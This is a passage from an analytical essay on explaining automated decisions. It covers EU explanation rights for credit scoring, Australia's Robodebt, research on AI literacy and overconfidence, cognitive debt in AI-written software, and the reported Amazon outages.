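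The EU Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances inadequate. The court ruled that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough if it was unintelligible. An explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, much like the one the vendor gave for the phone bill.

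The agency could not simply claim trade secrecy either. It had to give the disputed material to a court or a data protection authority, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much the customer could see. This is close to a federated explanation, because an official reads material that can be withheld from the customer, and it resembles Zittrain's escrow on a small scale.

The same court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the bureau could have said it had made no decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score was calculated.

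Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right for people seriously affected by decisions that rely on certain "high-risk" systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear account of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so a bank might avoid it by having an employee genuinely decide.

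Applicants may not be able to count on it for some time. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Credit scoring falls under the earlier date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so it is unclear how useful it will be before then. British courts may take account of the 2025 ruling but don't have to follow it.

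Article 86 also puts the duty to explain on the bank, which is the obvious place for the applicant to go. But the bank bought the score and can pass on only what its supplier tells it. A well-drafted contract could oblige the supplier to help, but it can't make the developer understand what her network has learned.

### When the parts interact

Even if the law worked perfectly and every institution answered fully and honestly, their separate answers might still not explain the system, because facts that matter little on their own can matter a great deal together.

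Suppose the applicant has recently moved house and changed jobs. A similar applicant who had done neither would score 0.200. With only the move, the score would be 0.220, and with only the new job, 0.230. With both, it is 0.794. Perhaps many past borrowers who had done both at once were running away from their debts.

The credit bureau supplied the address, and the bank took the job from the form. Each asks the vendor how much its own fact changes an otherwise similar applicant's score. The bureau learns that a move adds 0.020, and the bank learns that a new job adds 0.030. Both answers are true, but someone who added them would expect a score of 0.250 and would have explained about 8% of the rise.

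A common explainability method avoids the shortfall by sharing out the joint effect. It takes the average of what each fact adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

Move: (0.020 + 0.564) ÷ 2 = 0.292

New job: (0.030 + 0.574) ÷ 2 = 0.302

These two figures account for the whole rise of 0.594. Moving house isn't serious in itself, but an applicant who read the figures might think it was and advise his sister, who has had the same job for years, not to move before applying for a loan.

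Only someone who varied both facts at once would find the combination. The network takes in 50 facts, which make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, so asking each institution about its own contribution won't reveal the right one. The same thing happens between systems. Two booksellers used pricing rules that were each sensible alone but together raised the price of a book about flies to $1.7 million.

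A federated explanation therefore needs somebody responsible for how the parts connect. This person wouldn't have to understand every part, but would need the power to make the other bodies run tests together and hand over the results. Air crash investigators have such powers. No one in the loan chain does, except perhaps the regulator, who is unlikely to use them for one man's loan. Microsoft's outage lasted almost a day even though it was handled inside a single company, and six institutions and their lawyers would probably not have resolved it faster.

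### A simple formula that went unchecked

Australia's Robodebt scheme was easy to explain. From 2016, a government computer system compared the income people reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two seemed to disagree and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated how much benefit the person should have received.

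Take someone who was out of work from July to December and then earned A$26,000 from January to June. She really earned nothing for 13 fortnights and A$2,000 in each of the next 13. The formula gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight:

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

Suppose the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. While she was out of work, she correctly received 13 payments of A$500, or A$6,500. The formula put her earnings for that period at A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut each payment by A$450 and left her entitled to only A$650 in total. The government would then demand A$5,850 that she did not owe.

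The calculation is simple, and it is easy to see when it goes wrong. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits often have irregular ones. Lazar uses the case to show why the public needs to know which rules a system applies, and adds that the errors fell mostly on those least able to bear them. He describes income averaging as a rule already judged unconstitutional in the 1990s. The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 on the narrower ground that averaged income didn't prove a debt. By then it had wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

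The knowledge needed to stop the scheme already existed, spread across several institutions much as it would be under the federated proposal. Employers knew what they had paid each fortnight, and the tax office knew that its figures were annual. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled against such debts from 2017, but the department didn't appeal and decisions at that level weren't published, so other people with the same sort of debt never heard of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised the scheme's confusing letters, but let the averaging continue. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

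Every column of the loan table would have a yes for this scheme, and several people understood the whole of it well enough to see that it was wrong. Their understanding made little difference for about three years, because none of them could make the department stop. The department also had a reason not to listen, since the scheme was supposed to save money. The government itself certified the debts, which is a fairly serious argument against relying on the state to certify facts in its own disputes.

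The obstacle in Robodebt was the institution. In the loan case it is partly the machine, but only at one link. When the bank hides its cut-off, the vendor won't say which version it ran, or nobody has the job of testing two facts together, a legislature could change the rules and incentives responsible. But no disclosure order can give the developer knowledge she doesn't have. A regulator that couldn't get an explanation could still order the bank to stop using the network for loans, whereas the tribunal members who could explain Robodebt had no power to end it.

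Dividing explanation among many institutions would help most in cases like the phone bill, where somebody has the missing fact and the applicant knows what to ask. Lazar's reasonably competent citizen could have found the fault in Robodebt with a pocket calculator, but only after learning that the department was dividing by 26 and doubting an official letter enough to check the calculation.

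## The proposal to educate the public

Schools and governments could try to teach more people what is usually called AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly and judge their output. The term covers three different kinds of knowledge: how the systems work, how to check a particular output, and enough medicine, law or arithmetic to notice a mistake.

Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The developer of the loan model knows how networks learn but may have no idea whether a £38 phone bill helps predict if a borrower will repay. An experienced loan officer may recognise an absurd score without knowing what a network's weights are. An applicant who knows nothing about networks or lending can still compare his credit file with his bank statements.

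### What people should learn

Computing teachers tend to favour lessons on how systems work. Issa and Romeike argue in *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability* that technical explanations rarely help ordinary users, and that teachers should turn them into something people can learn. They suggest short lessons on the techniques a program uses, a map of its parts, an account of what happens to the user's data, and cards listing the program's limits.

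They tried these materials with PapagAI, a program that comments on students' reflective writing, in a university course of about 200 people, but the survey sample was only 18. The share who worried that AI could limit or misdirect human autonomy fell from 60% to 39%, while the share who feared for their privacy rose from 60% to 75%. Since 60% of 18 is 10.8, the figures can't all come from the same 18 students. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether anyone got better at spotting bad advice from PapagAI.

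Robin Welsch, a professor at Aalto University in Finland, is less keen on technical lessons. He says in the university's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be very technical without helping people work well with AI. He and his colleagues would rather get users to reflect on what they are doing. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gives a reason to encourage reflection. People normally check their work when it feels difficult, and a quick, fluent answer removes that feeling, especially for beginners.

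People can be taught to check websites. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford found in 2017 that professional fact-checkers judged unfamiliar sites better than historians with doctorates did. The historians read the page closely, while the fact-checkers left it and looked up who was behind it. Wineburg and other colleagues later had high school teachers teach the fact-checkers' method in six 50-minute lessons. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more than 228 who had their usual classes. But the method requires a second source, and a loan applicant who gets a score of 0.794 from an AI system can't look up what other people say about that score.

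In a 2007 essay on why critical thinking is so hard to teach, the psychologist Daniel Willingham argued that students can remember a rule such as "look at the issue from several sides" and still be unable to follow it if they don't know much about the issue. Kathryn's doctor needed subject knowledge to question her risk score. But nobody can learn enough medicine, law and accounting to check everything, which is why people divide the work.

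### A Finnish course, a European law and a school test

The best-known public course is Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened in 2018. Its makers first hoped to reach 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. Finland later paid for translations into the EU's other languages, and more than a million people have signed up, though probably far fewer have finished. The course is worth two university credits, which in Finland represent about 54 hours of work.

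It has six parts, on what AI is, problem solving, probability, machine learning, neural networks and the effects on society. One exercise is about breast screening. Suppose 5 in 100 women have breast cancer, the test finds 80 in 100 of the cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result to 10 in 100 healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive. Another 95 of the 950 healthy women test positive too. So the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

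40 ÷ (40 + 95) = 0.30

A person who can do this will read a hospital letter differently, whether or not a computer examined the scan. This skill probably changes more decisions than the lesson on neural networks does.

The EU went further and made AI literacy a legal duty. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission wanted staff to know what AI is, how it works, which AI their organisation uses and what its opportunities and dangers are. In *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, the Commission also warned that telling staff to read the instructions might not be enough.

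The EU softened the duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons: the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. The Commission and national governments must help, partly by publishing examples of what counts as compliance.

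The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the knowledge that "affected persons" need, but Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate the systems for the organisation. The bank therefore has to take steps to improve the clerk's AI literacy. It has to consider the applicant when it plans the clerk's training, but it doesn't have to teach the applicant anything.

In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 22 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in its international PISA survey in 2029. The new regulation lists the school framework as a resource governments could use, but that doesn't ensure that schools will teach it. Beijing, by contrast,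 has required its schools to teach at least eight class hours of AI a year since September 2025.

### Does AI literacy make people more careful?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in seven studies that people who know more about AI want to use it less, although most people expect the opposite. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and got 17 right on average. They then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its text unchanged). Each extra right answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student who got ten more questions right would be about half a point lower, a modest difference.

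Another study compared 27 countries and found that where people had more AI skills, as measured by things like job titles and online courses, fewer viewed AI products favourably. If one country's skills score was double another's, the share of people with a favourable view tended to be about six percentage points lower, or less than four after allowing for differences in national development. A third study asked 401 people how often they had used various AI tools in the previous six months, and those who knew less about AI reported using them more.

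Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems like magic to them. Someone who supposes that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny may feel some awe when it makes that prediction. People who know about pattern matching are less impressed. The less knowledgeable group also considered AI less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm didn't come from thinking it was more capable.

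The result depends on the task, though. In the last study, 1,006 people chose between AI and a human for ten tasks. People who knew less about AI preferred it more for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but the relationship reversed for other tasks. Calculating the risk of a loan seems closer to those other tasks, so a course on AI might make the applicant happier to accept his score. But all seven studies compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and none taught them anything. Willingness to use AI also isn't the same as accepting its mistakes.

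Tully and colleagues conclude that companies might do well to aim their AI products at people who know less about AI, and that making AI less mysterious could reduce its appeal. This is a slight problem for Article 4, which relies partly on the companies that sell AI to do the teaching.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own work with AI. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. They got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but thought they had got about 17. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study found the same pattern with 452 people, a comparison group without AI and a reward for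 judging accurately.

These results do not establish that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy by asking people to rate their own abilities, whereas Tully and colleagues set a test. People who think highly of themselves will probably rate both their knowledge of AI and their performance on the problems highly. Participants guessed their scores four points too high on average, so anyone more confident than average would usually be further from the truth. A simpler finding in Aalto's account of the study may matter more. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and took the answer.

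A randomised trial is better evidence about teaching. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu ran one in 2025 with students in their last year of high school. Half of them read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. Everyone then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students followed the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. But the students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations, so it had apparently made them more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

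A tutorial can do better when it is closer to the task. In 2023, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice, and gave some of them a tutorial showing how the advice could be wrong. People who overrated their own ability had been using the advice too little, and the tutorial worked well for them. But it may have made things worse for people who underrated themselves.

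Designers can also change the program instead of teaching the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback meant to make people monitor their own thinking led them to leave less of the work to an AI assistant. But when the 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test, the feedback group was no more accurate than the other four. All five groups guessed too low, by between half a point and one point out of six, so people who use AI don't always overrate themselves.

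### The illusion of explanatory depth

Teaching people about AI may also leave them thinking they understand it better than they do. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They ran the experiment with zippers and toilets that Sloman described, in which people rated their understanding lower after trying to write down how things worked.

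Before the first rating, the volunteers saw examples of deep and shallow understanding. After they had written their explanations and rated their understanding a second time, they had to answer a question that required a real grasp of the device, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. They then rated their understanding again, read an expert's explanation, and rated how much they had known at the start.

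Rozenblit and Keil then tried the same thing with facts such as capital cities, procedures such as baking biscuits, and the plots of films. Ratings fell much less or not at all. So people don't overestimate all their knowledge to the same degree. They know whether they can name the capital of Brazil, but they mistake being able to see the parts of a zipper for knowing how it closes.

A chatbot could easily cause the same illusion, because its user has just read a clear explanation and may not notice that they couldn't repeat it. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the ChatGPT study, suggests that AI systems ask users to explain their reasoning. Boyes (2025) recommends something similar, a short "explain-back" task before people hand in their work. That would take little effort, although a user in a hurry could ask the chatbot to write the explanation too.

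### Teaching what nobody knows

Explaining back also requires an explanation. Feldstein (2026), writing about educational technology in *Literally Nobody Understands AI. That’s bad*, doubts that anyone has one for modern AI. He says the usual accounts, such as "stochastic prediction," can't be used to predict anything and can't be proved wrong. One of his examples is a small model that Adam Karvonen trained only on written records of chess games. It learned to keep track of where the pieces were, and nobody can say how it learned this. Meanwhile, much larger models lose track of who did what in a long story. Teachers can't explain such differences if researchers don't understand them.

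Feldstein may put the limit in slightly the wrong place. To show how puzzling language models are, he supposes a vocabulary of 50,000 words and says that there are 1.25 trillion possible three-word sentences, far too many for a small model to consider in a second. The correct figure is 125 trillion (50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000). Someone who has taken a course on language models will also know that a model chooses roughly one word at a time, so it needs to score 50,000 words three times, or 150,000 in all, which is easy for a computer. Teaching this removes part of the puzzle, but it doesn't explain why the model gives sensible words high scores, and Feldstein seems to be right about that.

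He isn't against people learning. He thinks a motivated non-expert can follow the research by giving papers to a chatbot and asking it to teach them, though they would need to be fairly good at checking its answers.

### Who has to do the work

Teaching the public can also shift work from the makers of a system to the people it affects. David Buckingham, a British scholar of media education, has complained that governments like media literacy partly because it is easier than regulating the media. Governments could favor AI education for the same reason. If a bank scores 100,000 people a year and each of them needs ten hours of lessons, the lessons take a million hours, which is a year of full-time work for nearly 600 people. The bank might prevent more mistakes than the lessons would by spending a week improving its form.

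The calculation is a little unfair, because what people learn in those ten hours would also help them with letters from the tax office, the hospital and the landlord. Regulators also rarely investigate individual cases, so they partly depend on people who can recognise a bad decision and complain about it. But a bank shouldn't be able to defend a bad score by saying that the customer should have taken a course.

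In *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, Stamboliev (2023) wants lessons to cover who has power over AI. She starts from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning system to pick out likely fraudsters, which treated people without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. The authority wrongly demanded money from thousands of parents, many of whom could not contest the demands. Its employees couldn't check the system's decisions. The government eventually resigned.

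Many experts concluded that the authority should have had a more explainable system. Stamboliev agrees that this might have helped officials stop it earlier, but she doubts that it would have helped the parents much, because they had no way to stop it. She thinks that when computer scientists decide what needs explaining, people argue about the algorithm and forget to ask who chose to use it and why. For instance, a diagram of the network would not have shown that the government had promised rewards for finding fraud.

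Stamboliev would teach citizens to question the people who explain AI systems, and would give citizens a say before a system is put into use, perhaps through a public vote or a trial run that they judge. She also wants citizens to work with journalists and campaigners. Austria's public employment service planned to use an algorithm to help decide who got training and job offers, and its test phase showed bias against women and people over 50. According to Stamboliev, public opposition stopped the algorithm from being used.

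Robodebt supports her argument, since several people understood the scheme and couldn't stop it. But her proposal lacks detail, and she admits that she doesn't know who would run the education and that politics is hard to teach. The Austrian campaigners also had to know about the bias before they could object to it, so they depended on the kind of explanation she thinks gets too much attention.

### Ten hours and a letter

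Suppose a woman in Leeds gets a letter from the benefits office. A computer has compared the £900 she declared for May 2026 with payroll records that show £1,800. The office wants £495 back, which is 55p for each extra pound.

Knowing to ask which dates the £1,800 covers would help her more than a lesson on neural networks. The office tells her it counted from 30 April to 29 May. Her bank statement shows April's wages on Thursday 30 April and May's on Friday 29 May, as her employer paid early because the 31st was a Sunday. The computer has therefore counted two months' wages in one month.

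British courts have dealt with much the same problem. In 2020 four single mothers won a Court of Appeal case over Universal Credit payments that went wrong when two monthly paydays fell in one assessment period, and they didn't have to explain any software to do so.

A ten-hour course might spend four hours on payslips, dates and percentages, and two on how to ask for the records behind a decision, including any legal right to an explanation. Two more could cover getting a second opinion, one could cover appeals and deadlines, and one could cover how automated systems often go wrong, for example by mixing up two people with the same name. These proportions are a guess. A short course can help, though, since Wineburg's lessons took only five hours and made a difference.

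The course would do less for her if the letter said only that a system had rated her claim as high risk. She could check the facts the system used but not the rating. Her best move might then be to follow Stamboliev's recommendation and find other people with the same letter, then take it to a journalist or a welfare rights group.

If she appeals the benefits office's decision and turns out to be wrong, she loses an afternoon and still owes £495. Wrongly distrusting a hospital letter saying software has found something on her mammogram could do her more harm. On the figures in the Helsinki exercise, she probably doesn't have cancer, but the chance is still 3 in 10. If her ten hours had taught her only to distrust computers, as the text in Tartu seems to have done, she might not go back for the second test.

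## Do maintainers still understand the systems they run?

A system's maintainers, the people who keep it working, repair it and change it, have to understand things that its users can leave to others. The woman in Leeds doesn't need to know why the benefits office's program counted two months' wages as one, but somebody at the office does, or it will send the same letter to other people whose employers pay early.

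Software is a good test of whether maintainers still understand their systems, because it runs most infrastructure and AI now writes much of it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its tool, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase by May 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its share of AI-written code is probably well above most companies'.

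### A theory in the programmers' heads

In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of their program, and that the code is secondary. He used "theory" to mean the knowledge that lets a programmer explain what the program does, change it sensibly and find the fault when it fails. He didn't think anyone could write all of this knowledge down.

One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had its full code, detailed documentation and advice from the group who wrote it. Even so, they proposed several patches that would have ruined the design. The original group saw this at once and suggested simpler changes that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without that advice, and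 after about ten years their additions had made the structure useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it goes on running. Frank Ginac, who is in charge of AI at a Texas software company, explains in *Epistemological Debt* (2026) that Naur saw two remedies: ask the original team, or discard the code and work out a new solution from the beginning. Ginac thinks neither works for AI-written code. If nobody formed a theory of a change when the model wrote it, there is nobody to ask. A team can easily discard the code and have the model write it again, but the programmers learn nothing from that.

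### What the debt consists of

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt." *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), which she co-authored, defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. Storey distinguishes it from "intent debt," a missing record of the goals and reasons behind the code, and from technical debt, which is in the code itself, so a team with clean code can still have a lot of cognitive debt.

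Under this definition, ignorance counts as debt only if it hinders the team's work. One programmer's ignorance does no harm if a colleague who knows the answer is available.

Ginac's "epistemological debt" is slightly different. Its principal is the share of the system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. If the earlier loan table had a column for every behaviour, the principal would be the proportion of columns with only noes. The debt falls due when the system fails and someone has to work out why, and part of it could remain for years without causing harm. This improves on Zittrain's intellectual debt, which had no clear due date, although a team still can't know the date in advance.

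Ginac describes two ways of getting into this debt. In the first, an engineer who is new to a system pastes an error message into an LLM and accepts the patch it returns. When the patch fails, he pastes in the new error and repeats the process, perhaps dozens of times, without ever forming a theory of the system.

In the second case, an engineer wrote the part of a payment service that retries failed payments, and three years later she still knows it better than anyone. Over six months, AI-written changes rework it. She approves each one, and every test passes. Then the service starts charging some customers twice. She looks at the check she designed to catch repeated payments and finds it working as intended. One of the changes had given every retry a new identifying key, so her check treats each retry as a new payment. She still remembers how she designed the code, but her understanding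 of it is six months out of date.

Both engineers are invented, and Ginac admits that he has no direct measurements of the second problem. It is still the more interesting one, because the experienced engineer did review the changes, which is the usual safeguard.

The debt can grow quickly. Suppose a team's AI tools add 10,000 lines of code a week and its members can absorb 4,000. After ten weeks, the unexplained code comes to

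(10,000 − 4,000) × 10 = 60,000 lines

If the team fully understood the 140,000 lines of code it started with, it now can't explain a quarter of its 240,000 lines. To catch up, it would have to add no new code for 15 weeks.

The 10,000 figure is plausible. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up on reading them. But line counts are a crude measure, because thousands of lines may be routine code that nobody will ever need to read, while the fault in the payment service might take up only one. The calculation also assumes that the team forgets nothing and that the lines it has absorbed never change, so it does not account for the second engineer's problem.

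### An experiment with planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people understand code that an LLM wrote for them. Thirty-eight students, academics and professional developers took part, and 35 finished. The experiment used a crossover design, in which each person goes through every condition and so serves as their own comparison.

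The study used three small programming tasks in Java: removing the line break from the end of a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each participant wrote the code for one task themselves, used an LLM chat for another, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Participants read each task before learning whether they could use the LLM, and their code had to pass a set of tests. The researchers didn't tell them that their understanding of the code would be examined later, because knowing this might have led them to study it unusually hard.

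The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the two programs the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A "plus" might become a "minus," or a condition might be reversed. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, with no LLM and no way to run it.

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
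| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found (adjusted) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants searched their own code 20% faster than the generated code and found 11% more errors in their own, a difference of about a third of an error per person with four errors to find. Both differences come from raw averages, and Oertel and colleagues didn't test either one separately. They tested the combined measure in the last row, after adjusting for the task, the order and the participants' experience and skill.

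On that measure, people needed 21.7% less time per error in self-written code than in generated code. The p-value was 0.043, which means that if there were really no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about four times in 100. This only just passes the usual limit of five in 100, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 38%. The difference between generated and unseen code is much more secure. People needed 52.3% less time per error in generated code, with a p-value below 0.001. (One sentence in the paper has self-written code taking longer than unseen code, but this is a slip.)

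The firmest result is that participants understood code they had prompted, checked and corrected far better than code they had never seen, which is fairly good news for people who use LLMs. Programming took them an average of 14 and a half minutes with the LLM and nearly 25 without it. They saved about ten minutes and lost 30 seconds when they later returned to the code, so they would have to return some 20 times to lose the time they had saved. But they also missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a missed error can do much more harm than losing ten minutes.

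The experiment may have measured memory as much as understanding. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own programs, and for 34.3% of those they found in the generated ones. Naur might not have seen this as a flaw, since remembering why you wrote a line is part of having a theory of it. But participants were tested in the same session, and after six months they might find their own code nearly as unfamiliar as the LLM's.

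How people used the LLM seems to have mattered. Oertel and colleagues measured what share of each final program came straight from the LLM, and how much of the task description the participant had pasted into the prompts. Participants who scored high on both measures took much longer to find errors. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and participants chose how to use the chat, so those who pasted everything may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

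Participants had some idea of how well they understood a program. They needed about 20% less time per error for each point higher they rated their understanding on a five-point scale. Still, 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings gave their own program and the generated one the same score, while 12 rated their own higher. One of them said of checking the generated code, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

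Each task required only a single method, a short block of code that does one job, whereas a maintainer may face a million lines. Three participants who saw little difference between the two kinds of code said they expected to see a difference in larger programs. The researchers used a small LLM that ran on their own equipment (Qwen3-32B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off), and it never got the grades task right on the first attempt. Participants therefore had to help, and they may have learned something by doing so. A stronger model might leave them with less to do, so that they learn less, or it might write code closer to what they expected.

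The participants also used a chatbot rather than an agent, which is a program that edits files and runs commands by itself. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students who built a website. Afterwards, those who had used a coding agent could recall less of their own code, and explain less of its purpose, than those who had used a chatbot. But they also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. These studies are small, and none followed a team maintaining a real system.

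### What programmers say about their own teams

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by working programmers. The recurring complaint is that gaps in understanding grow unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until someone has to change or explain it. One writer says a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation if nobody understands the system. Another points out that a senior engineer who leaves still remembers things and has left notes and messages, whereas the contents of an AI session disappear when the session ends.

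The programmers also suggest remedies. Some won't accept a change until its author can explain what it does, how it could fail and why they chose that approach. One has set up an AI agent that quizzes developers about the code it has written and blocks the change until they can answer. Others generate only as much code as they can review in one sitting, or have two people retype complicated generated code together and talk it through.

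These sources are good evidence of what some programmers worry about and what they have tried. They can't show how common the problem is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding," so they were unlikely to find a team whose AI-written code had run for a year without trouble. Many of the articles responded to a February 2026 post by Storey. The reviewers left out any that merely repeated her view, but the rest are hardly independent of it. Nobody has tested whether a team that uses the proposed remedies understands its system better a year later.

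Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees used such agents in their own work, and 16 said they now wrote software faster. One had not written any code himself in six months but had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines. At another organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. The person who reported this couldn't say what the extra lines were worth.

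Several interviewees described code that nobody had understood before it went into use. The agents wrote very long functions and left old versions in place beside the new ones, so a reader had to make sense of both. Teams often knew about these problems. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," said one engineer, who felt he had no choice but to carry on. This doesn't fit very well with Ginac's account, which expects maintainers to believe they understand, and it differs from the review's complaint about unnoticed debt. Probably both happen, and a team is better off if it knows where the problems in its code are.

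When such code breaks, some teams hand the repair back to the AI. One developer described asking the agent to find and fix the cause of a bug, then running regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. The team then relies on the code's test record, which a reliabilist might accept if the tests were thorough. But tests cover only the failures somebody thought of, and they had presumably already missed this bug. Only 53.9% of the builders surveyed rated the practice effective, the lowest score of the 12 practices in the study.

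They were more favourable, at 67.1%, to one interviewee's idea of keeping the specifications and tests and having AI rewrite the program whenever it needed changing. Ginac would rightly say that this produces new code without any understanding, but people who can state exactly what a program must do already understand something important about it, even if they have never read the code.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures too. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, and 55 of the 80 survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The respondents' ratings of the practices were opinions, and nobody measured how long repairs took. People who build coding agents have reasons to praise them, so their complaints about unreadable code are perhaps a little more convincing than their reports of working faster.

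### Amazon's outages

Amazon, an early enthusiast for AI coding, had a series of outages that many people took as proof that maintainers were losing control. Ginac recounts that in 2024 the company reported using an AI tool to update tens of thousands of programs, and that its developers had accepted 79% of the tool's automatically generated code reviews without further changes. That figure doesn't show whether anyone understood the changes, since the developers may have left them alone because they were correct.

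According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Amazon called the claim of a second outage entirely false. It said the only outage, in December 2025, affected a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and that the cause was an employee's mistake in setting access permissions, which could have happened with any tool. But the company did start requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

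Amazon's shopping site then began to fail. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, which led to nearly 120,000 lost orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors, according to *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a summary of a Business Insider report. On 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. There were four serious incidents in a week, according to a Financial Times report cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

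The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting Amazon scheduled for 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. One contributing factor it listed was new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established." According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

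Amazon denied most of what people concluded from this. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an out-of-date internal wiki. The company described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user's mistake spread so far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI, contrary to the Ars Technica headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that internal documents described a temporary programme to slow changes to about 335 critical systems.

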